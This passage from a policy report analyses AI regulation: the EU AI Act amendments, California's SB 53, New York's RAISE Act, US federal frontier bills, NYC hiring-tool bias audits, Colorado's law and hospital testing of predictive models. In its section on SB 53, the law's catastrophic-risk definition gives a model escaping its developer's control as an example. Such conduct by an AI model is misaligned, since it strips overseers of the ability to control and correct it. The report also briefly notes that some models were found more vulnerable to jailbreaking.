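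The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary pledge to prepare for the Act. A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, 13.33% expected a rise of 50 to 80%, and 26.67% expected a rise of 20 to 50%. The rest gave no figure. Using the midpoint of each range and 80% for the top group, the average is 34% only if respondents who gave no figure are counted as zero. Excluding them would give about 57%. All three shares are multiples of one-fifteenth, so the estimate may be based on as few as 15 replies.

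The largest saving has partly disappeared because it depended on abolishing the duty to train staff, which the final law only softened. Lawmakers also kept the registration duty but reduced the information required. The delay saves money only if the standards are ready by the new dates.

The Commission estimates a total saving of €297 million to €433 million, of which relief for small mid-caps accounts for less than 1%. It gives no separate estimate in euros for the simpler quality management open to about 7,000 more small and medium-sized firms. Its figures also exclude the cost to people who are wrongly rejected for a job or a loan while the rules are on hold. The Commission did no full impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical, though a 16-month delay to the main duties is hard to describe as technical.

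### Whether the changes go too far

Nine civil-society groups argue that the amendments weaken the Act before most of it has taken effect. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises their joint analysis, points out that organisations already use AI in workplaces, health care and policing, so the delay leaves the people affected unprotected for longer. The groups also object that AI in machinery will now come mainly under machinery law, which deals with physical safety and may overlook how a system monitors workers or sets their pace. They warn that companies will treat the period before any new law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

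The dispute over registration shows why critics were suspicious. A provider can decide for itself that a system used in hiring is not high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. The Commission wanted to drop the requirement that such providers list these systems in a public database, which would have saved each provider about €100. Without the listing, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing a provider that had wrongly exempted itself. The critics got most of what they wanted on registration.

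Niestadt reports that European consumer groups also opposed the relief for small mid-caps. That objection is weaker because the relief leaves the safety requirements in place. The delay is the more serious concession, and it benefits large providers as much as small ones.

### Whether they only postpone the problem

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes almost the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She argues that the Act's faults lie in its design and that the amendments mostly change its dates. The same standards are supposed to work for health care, policing and education, though a standard that suits one may be nearly useless in another. Too few assessment bodies are qualified to check products that come under several laws. Only a handful of frontier developers can say with confidence whether a model exceeds 10^25 operations. Raposo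 adds that uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with it.

Her argument is strongest for small providers, who told the Commission that they wanted guidance, support tools and simpler compliance more than changes to the law. Her point about compute matters less to them, because the one-third rule has a fallback and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold.

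Missing standards are only part of the reason for the delay. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli notes that the standards are voluntary and that providers can show compliance in other ways, whereas the Act cannot work without national authorities to enforce it. On this view, the extra time is useful if governments spend it setting up those authorities. Small firms still need the standards more than large ones do, because following a published standard is much cheaper than working out their own way to prove that a system is accurate enough.

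The Commission had proposed starting the rules only after it confirmed that standards or similar help were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, also wanted the start tied to the availability of help. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asked for fixed dates, and the lawmakers chose the ones it had proposed. Fixed dates make planning easier, but the rules will start whether or not the help is ready. The Commission's guidance on monitoring products after sale, which includes a template, is due on 2 September 2027. If it arrives on time, a small provider of hiring software will have three months to use it before the rules start.

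## Frontier laws in California and New York, and the federal proposals

The EU regulates frontier developers and the makers of hiring software in one law. American states have passed separate laws for frontier developers. These laws place no duties on a firm that only uses a model. California's governor signed the first in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted their own, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Several proposals in Congress would create a national system, but they differ on whether states could keep their own laws.

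### California's two thresholds

Under California's law, SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's line for systemic risk. The company is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives the two groups different duties:

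| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| With each new or substantially changed model | Publish contact details, release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions | Also publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | None | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Models used inside the company | No regular reports | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
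| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Same |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute materially, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. An invented case citation in a legal memo falls far below this threshold.

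The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, tests for them and decides whether to release a model. The state does not choose the thresholds or tests. A large developer must follow its own framework, so it has some influence over how strict its obligations are.

At the chip speed and price used earlier for the EU's thresholds, 10^26 operations would cost about $210 million, so no small firm will reach this threshold by training a model from scratch. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models had crossed it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major labs to follow soon.

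SB 53 requires nothing of deployers or of developers below its threshold. A law office that witnessed a critical safety incident could report it to the state but would not have to. Legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that those companies' models might eventually pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

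### New York copies the coverage test

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

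The original version of the RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, which has no cost test. This change will matter more as computing gets cheaper. If the $210 million estimate is about right, a model at the 10^26-operation threshold would have fallen outside the original law once computing prices dropped by just over half.

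Like California, New York has two levels of duties. According to Davis Polk, developers will have to file disclosures and report safety incidents, and the largest must also publish and follow a risk framework. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. The duties fall on the developer, not on a New York business that uses the model. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists an exemption for academic institutions that California lacks.

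New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the state's banks and insurers, will write the detailed rules and enforce them. It could therefore make the duties heavier without new legislation, much as American bank examiners did with the 2011 model guidance. But the department would have difficulty extending them to small firms, because the statute itself defines who is a frontier developer.

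Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that New York's amended law closely tracks California's, with a few important differences. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. States are copying one another's AI laws much as bank regulators copied the Basel rules, but the effect on small firms is different. The Basel Committee let each country decide which banks to cover, whereas California set numerical thresholds for coverage and New York copied them, so the standard spread to another state without reaching smaller companies.

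### Whether fine-tuning makes a small firm a frontier developer

Suppose the legal-software company uses 10^21 operations to fine-tune a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The fine-tuning takes over 20 times as much compute as the $90 job described earlier, but only a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold.

SB 53 adds up the computing power used for the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning", so the company's version is a frontier model. Whether the company is a frontier developer is less clear. The definition requires that the person who trained the model "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, which seems to count only the company's own use. But the threshold includes the original training run, and the statute does not explicitly require the same company to have carried it out. The statute also refers to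 changes a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", which could be another company's model.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the compute count as cumulative. That is clearly right for the model, but it does not settle whether a company takes on computing that somebody else paid for. The answer changes who comes under the law:

| Company | Its own computing | Total for the model | Frontier developer if only its own computing counts? | Frontier developer if the total counts? |
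|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab that trains a model from scratch | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Software company that fine-tunes the lab's model | 10^21 | Just over 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| Company that adds heavy training to another firm's model of 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | No | Yes |

Counting only a company's own computing fits the words "has used" better and fits the legislature's wish to spare smaller companies. Counting the total would also have absurd results. A supermarket chain with $5 billion in revenue that fine-tuned a frontier model to answer customers' questions would become a large frontier developer and have to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. So the software company is probably not a frontier developer.

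But this interpretation leaves a gap when two companies each do about half of the training. In the example with 6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations, the finished model exceeds the threshold, but neither company is a frontier developer. The EU's one-third rule would cover the company that did the later training. California could close the gap with a similar minimum share, which would still exclude ordinary fine-tuning.

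If a court decided that the software company was a frontier developer, the company's new duties would be fairly light. It would have to publish the basic facts about its model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would need a framework and have to test for dangerous capabilities only if it belonged to a group with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that crosses the EU's line with a systemic-risk model takes on far heavier duties.

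### Four federal proposals

| Proposal in 2026 | Who has duties | Effect on state law | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Large frontier developers | Blocks laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft; sponsors turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Blocks some rules for AI developers, with no end date | In committee in September; updated text promised in November |
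| Senate draft (September) | AI firms | Overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation in September |
| SAFE AI Act (November) | Frontier developers | Sets a minimum that states can exceed | Outline; bill text still to come |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would require large frontier developers to plan for risks before releasing new models and to report critical safety incidents. It would bar states from regulating AI development for three years but still let them regulate its use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

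DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but opposed passing it unless Congress narrowed its effect on state law.

The sponsors narrowed the draft. Capitol Releases describes the FRONTIER Act as a reworked version of part of it, following seven weeks of comments. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July and was still there in September. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later. The July text may therefore change.

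Less is public about the Senate draft. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms and the power to block unsafe models. A duty of care requires a firm to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Frontier laws use numerical thresholds to exclude small firms, but a duty of care doesn't inherently exclude firms below a certain size. If the final text defined "AI firms" broadly, a small firm that modifies a model, or even one that only deploys it, might have to show that it had tested its product reasonably well.

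The SAFE AI Act would require frontier developers to produce safety frameworks and incident reports. One of its sponsors calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs' office published the outline on the same day as Trahan's update, and the House now has two bipartisan proposals with opposite approaches to the states.

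### How the FRONTIER Act could affect smaller firms

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's compute threshold but replaces its revenue test. A frontier developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates together had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

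All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed it. Very large developers would need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months.

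The bill has the same ambiguity about fine-tuning as SB 53, and its definition of a frontier developer lacks the helpful words "has used" found in California's. A wrong guess could be expensive because the maximum penalty, which applies to frontier developers of any size, is $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues.

Companies that only deploy AI have no evaluation duties under the bill, and states could still regulate how they use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill's clause on state law is aimed at statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. But the clause protects every AI developer, which the bill defines as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, even for internal use. That includes small companies that modify models, such as the legal-software company. No state could impose new duties on it to disclose,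 audit or report catastrophic risks, and the federal act would not impose those duties either.

That suits the software company, which poses little catastrophic risk. But it would also stop California from passing further laws that its lawmakers thought might one day be needed for smaller companies. The federal government could not easily cover those companies instead, because the responsible official could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made dangerous capabilities possible with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law.

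The bill's emergency powers could affect a small firm more directly. If a frontier model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict it, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions and later models trained largely on the original model's outputs, unless it provided otherwise.

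The order would bind the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knowingly acted with them. A software company that rented the model through the developer's service would lose access at once, and so would its law-office customers. It is less clear whether an order would bind a company that had downloaded the weights earlier and worked independently. A small firm that depends on one frontier model would be wise to have tested its product on another model it could switch to.

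### Voluntary federal testing

A few days before the June draft, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that writes voluntary standards, also tests models. It found that DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Carnegie Endowment's analysis of SB 53.

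Published comparisons like this help small companies choose a model, because these companies could not easily run the comparisons themselves. However, the comparisons do not test what a company adds to the model.

### Ways to stay below the thresholds

DeepSeek's latest models in October 2025 fell below California's training-compute threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, even though they had known weaknesses. This documented case is not clearly regulatory arbitrage, which requires a firm to have deliberately placed itself outside a rule. The governor had signed the law only the month before, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have chosen its training compute to avoid it.

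The other possibilities are conjecture based on the wording of the laws. One is distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens that a frontier model has written. Using the same approximation as for the EU's thresholds, the training takes:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 operations

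That is less than 1/500 of California's threshold. Generating the tokens also takes computing, but a frontier model with a trillion parameters would need only about 2 × 10^24 operations to do it. SB 53 does not mention the computing used to train the larger model, although the smaller model learns some of the larger one's abilities. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order could apply to the smaller model, but the ordinary testing and reporting duties would not.

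Building on an open-weight model is simpler still. If the original model is below the threshold, ordinary fine-tuning will not push it over. If it is above the threshold, its developer has to publish a report on it, and a company that downloads and fine-tunes it probably has no duties. Small firms have good commercial reasons to distill models and to build on open ones, since distilled models are cheaper to run and open ones are often free. It would be very hard to tell which firms also wanted to avoid a law that was unlikely to apply to them anyway.

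Dividing work among companies looks more like true arbitrage. Suppose a research lab trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $100 million a year by licensing it to an independent company, which sells it to the public for $2 billion. Under SB 53, the lab is a frontier developer but not a large one, and the seller is not a developer, so neither company has to publish a framework. If the seller controlled the lab, the law would combine their revenues and the lab would be a large frontier developer.

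The FRONTIER Act would treat a lab as large if it had spent $1 billion on AI development in three years, regardless of who sold the product, and had more than $50 million in revenue. A lab that raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its models were.

If developers begin to avoid the thresholds, outsiders may not notice. Economists could detect bunching because thousands of banks regularly report their assets. But few models are near 10^26 operations, and outsiders often have to estimate how much computing went into them. SB 53 does require the Department of Technology to consider, in its annual review, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

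### Regulating companies instead of models

In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop frontier AI, rather than AI models or their uses. Supporters of rules on use want to leave developers free to experiment, while supporters of rules on models want to spare users the compliance burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan see serious objections to both approaches. They argue that rules on use can be as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so.

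There are good reasons to place duties on the whole company. A compute threshold goes out of date quickly because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less training compute. Many of the risks also depend more on how a company behaves than on any single model. Thieves may steal the weights before release, or staff may give an untested model too much access to the company's own systems. A company-wide duty can cover both risks without anyone having to decide whether the latest version counts as a new model.

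Small firms would benefit as well. If a company's own spending decides whether it is covered, the question about fine-tuning no longer arises, because the software company spends far too little to be covered, whatever model it starts from. Obernolte and Trahan make a similar case for their bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), presenting the link to development spending as a way to spare smaller firms.

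The main objection is that a model does not become safer because its developer is small. A new lab could train four models at California's compute threshold, at $210 million each, before its spending reached $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act would then give it 90 days to publish a framework. Silicon Valley Bank similarly outgrew its rules before the stricter ones took effect. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act reduce this problem by keeping a compute test alongside the company test, so that such a lab at least has to report incidents and describe its models.

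Spending is also easier to rearrange than a bank's assets. A company can buy a finished model from an independent lab instead of paying to develop one, or move research to a partner it does not control. The FRONTIER Act's definition of AI development spending includes security and evaluation, so a developer that has spent $990 million over three years could cross the $1 billion threshold by spending another $10 million on safety tests.

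## When employers and hospitals were expected to test AI tools themselves

The frontier laws place no duties on deployers, but some deployers have been required or advised to test AI tools. New York City passed a law on hiring software in 2021, two years before the first frontier safety policies. Colorado followed in 2024 with a law on AI in important decisions, and several organisations have advised American hospitals to test predictive models. None of these laws or recommendations came from frontier rules, but they provide evidence of what happens when deployers are expected to do the evaluation.

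### New York's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), holds the employer responsible for the audit even if a vendor built the tool, and mentions no exemption for small employers.

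The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 men and 42 women, the selection rates are 50% and 42%. The impact ratio for women is 0.84 (0.42 ÷ 0.50). For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

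American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The ratio is unreliable for a small employer. From ten men and ten women, the tool might advance five men and four women, for a ratio of 0.8. If it advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.6. The city therefore lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. If there are still too few records, the auditor can use test data, for which the city has set no requirements.

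A vendor can arrange one pooled audit for many customers, which makes compliance affordable for small firms. But a pooled audit can hide differences in outcomes between employers who use the same tool differently. One may interview everyone in the top half of the ranking, while another interviews only the top 5%, where the gap between men and women could be much wider.

### Few employers published an audit

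In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

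The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used automated tools at all, and the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software when only one needs an audit, and outsiders can't see how much weight each gives the output. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent by email.

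Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance": a missing audit could mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law did not apply to it. Consumer Reports emailed the employers to check the findings, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from companies that had hired Cornell University students, so it provides little evidence about small local businesses.

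Some employers seem to have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day. An employer that fears a bad result therefore has a reason to publish nothing or to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

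### What the published audits missed

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. For 25 reports from 2023, they found only 13 follow-ups from 2024. Some employers may have stopped using the tools, but the law requires those that still use them to have a new audit every year.

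In this larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers did publish unfavourable figures. The earlier study found a small number of low ratios, but the two results are compatible because one audit contains many ratios.

A high ratio may be unreliable if many applicants have not stated their sex or race. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, another 20 applicants might have left their sex blank. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have advanced 42 of 120 women, or 35%, and the ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.70.

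Such gaps affected 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, an assumption they acknowledge is extreme. The figure would be 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.

Another 16% of the reports relied on test data. In some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the audit didn't measure how the tool treats real people. The employer could still publish the result as its bias audit because the city had set no standard for test data.

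### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city officials had not followed their own review procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

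The city mostly waited for complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called its hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible. Complaints are also a poor way to find employers that ignore the law completely, because applicants who receive no notice may not know that a tool assessed them.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools, but it did not plan to change the rules. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes no new rule on hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

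Enforcement may still become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect generally more aggressive action from the department, which has gained money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. More inspections would help with missing and faulty audits, but officials would still have to establish how much weight an employer gives a tool before they could show the law applied.

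### Colorado dropped its tests before they began

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have covered many more decisions, including those about jobs, housing, education and health care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the Act as modelled on the EU's approach of matching duties to risk. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that deployers of high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination and carry out an impact assessment every year. Developers would have had to give deployers information about the system's risks.

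The act excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the impact assessment, a risk-management programme and certain public disclosures. To qualify, a deployer had to use the system as its developer intended, pass on the developer's impact assessment to consumers, and not train the system on its own data. A 20-person lettings agency could have relied on the developer's assessment of a tenant-screening tool, but not if it had retrained the tool on data about its past tenants. Even when exempt, the agency would have owed applicants reasonable care.

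The condition about training makes sense, because a developer can't assess a version it has never seen. But a tool can also perform differently without being retrained if the people it assesses are different. The exemption left small deployers to handle that risk under the vague duty of reasonable care.

Nobody found out how well this would work. Governor Jared Polis had signed the act despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and soon joined calls to change it. Government Technology reported that in August 2025 he signed a bill that delayed the act from 1 February to 30 June 2026 but kept its main duties. A working group then spent months on a replacement.

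The act also faced a lawsuit from xAI, a frontier developer. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in April 2026, and three days later a federal magistrate judge put enforcement on hold, according to LawFuel. Legislators passed the replacement, which Morrison Foerster (2026) called a last-minute overhaul, 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Polis signed it on 14 May, so the original act never took effect.

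Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that legislators adopted the working group's proposal almost word for word. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual assessments but retains duties to inform people and keep records. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the law applies when an automated tool materially influences an important decision. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it.

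Under the new law, a person can request human review of the decision, according to Mondaq. That could correct an individual mistake, such as a tool misreading someone's work history, but it is much less useful for finding bias against a group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 42% of women, no rejected woman can tell from her own case that the rates differ. Somebody has to compare the results for all applicants, and the law no longer requires deployers to do so.

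### How many hospitals test their models

Hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, which patients will deteriorate or return soon after going home. In a 2025 Health Affairs study of survey answers from 2,425 American hospitals, Nong and colleagues found that 65% used such models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

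Most hospitals bought their models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models and at those with high profit margins. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that it was less common at rural hospitals and those in deprived areas. Nong told the University of Minnesota that better-funded hospitals could design models for their own patients and test them in-house, while poorer ones bought products that might not suit local patients.

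*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74% had tested some for bias. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 61% and 44%, which appear to count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models. On that stricter measure, accuracy testing rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and bias testing from 44% to 57%.

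The stricter measure also shows which hospitals were behind in 2024:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested most or all models for accuracy | Tested most or all for bias | Monitored most or all after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
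| Part of a larger system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Belonging to a larger system matters more than size. The gap in accuracy testing between small and large hospitals is nine percentage points, while the gap between independent hospitals and members of a larger system is 35. The share of independent hospitals testing for accuracy did not grow between 2023, when it was 44%, and 2024, when it was 41%. Small hospitals with a large parent organisation can borrow its analysts instead of having to find their own.

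The figures may overstate how much local testing took place. Hospitals reported their own testing, only about half answered the survey, and a quick check counted the same as a thorough study. The question also covered tests on data from the hospital "or health system", so a rural hospital could count a test on patients at a distant city hospital in the same system.

In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and only about 3% said they had tested none. Yet 74% named more than one person or group responsible for evaluation. Chang and colleagues compare this arrangement to banking, where separate teams run models, manage their risks and audit the work. A hospital can adopt that structure and still have too few analysts to do the testing.

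### A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, built a model to warn staff about sepsis and introduced it at hundreds of hospitals. According to *Bending the patient safety curve*, no critical evaluation had been published at the time. One health system then tested the model on its own patients. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It identified a patient whom doctors had not already treated promptly in only 7% of cases.

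The model also scored 0.63 on a common measure of accuracy, well below its advertised performance. This is the chance that the model will give a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes most failures of predictive accuracy in health care to differences between the patients a model was originally tested on and those at the hospital using it. Hospitals also differ in how they work. A model might learn to treat an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. It could then appear to predict sepsis well in old records, but at a hospital where doctors order antibiotics only once they are sure of the diagnosis, its warning would come too late to help.

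Even a model that recognises sepsis equally well everywhere can be useful in one hospital and a nuisance in another. Take a model that catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients:

| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital where 10% have sepsis | Hospital where 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 47% | 14% |

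In the second hospital, about six of every seven warnings are false, and nurses may start to ignore them. The vendor's figures for the model would be accurate, but the hospital would need its own sepsis rate to see the problem.

The Epic test does not show how much of the shortfall came from local conditions, because the model may have been weaker than advertised everywhere. Either way, the hospitals using it needed someone other than the vendor to check it. One health system had the staff to do so, and its findings warned the others.

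### Shared testing for hospitals

A small hospital has too few patients to repeat that study, much as a small bank has too few loans to check a credit model. If a model meant to catch 80% of sepsis cases catches six of ten cases at a rural hospital, the shortfall could be bad luck. If ten such hospitals pooled their records and the model caught 60 of 100 cases, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

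Larger health systems already provide this kind of shared testing for their member hospitals, which probably explains part of the gap between those hospitals and independent ones. Members of the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, have proposed a similar national service, in which a network of assurance laboratories would test models on data from many places and report how they performed for different groups of patients. Independent hospitals could then read these reports instead of hiring a data scientist.

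Other forms of help make testing cheaper but still leave hospitals to do it. In 2024 Epic released free software for checking models against a hospital's own records. This may help Epic's customers most, and they were already doing more testing. That year, 80% of hospitals using the leading record supplier had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other hospitals. Nong and colleagues recommend technical support and training as well as tools, which seems right, since hospitals also need staff with time to run the software.

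A laboratory's report can show that a model is weak in general or for rural patients as a group, but not whether nurses at a particular hospital respond to the model's warnings. The hospital would still have to do some monitoring itself, though counting warnings and checking what staff did about them is far easier than measuring a model's accuracy from scratch.

Generative AI makes sharing harder. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Its most common use was writing clinical notes from recordings of appointments. A sepsis warning can be marked right or wrong, but a reviewer has to read a note to check for errors such as a missing allergy.

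About half of the hospitals using AI also said they had developed some of their tools themselves. Richwine and colleagues think most of these were commercial models that hospitals modified, for example by rewriting the instructions. A laboratory that tested the original product would not have tested those versions.

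## How contracts, buyers and insurers pass evaluation demands to small firms

Even when no AI law requires a company to test its product, the company may have to promise tests, reviews or records in its contracts. One example is an invented company with 40 employees that sells a claims assistant to insurers. The assistant uses a model rented from a frontier developer to read a claim file and recommend paying, reducing or refusing the claim. The company's figures are also invented, but the documents it has to deal with are real.

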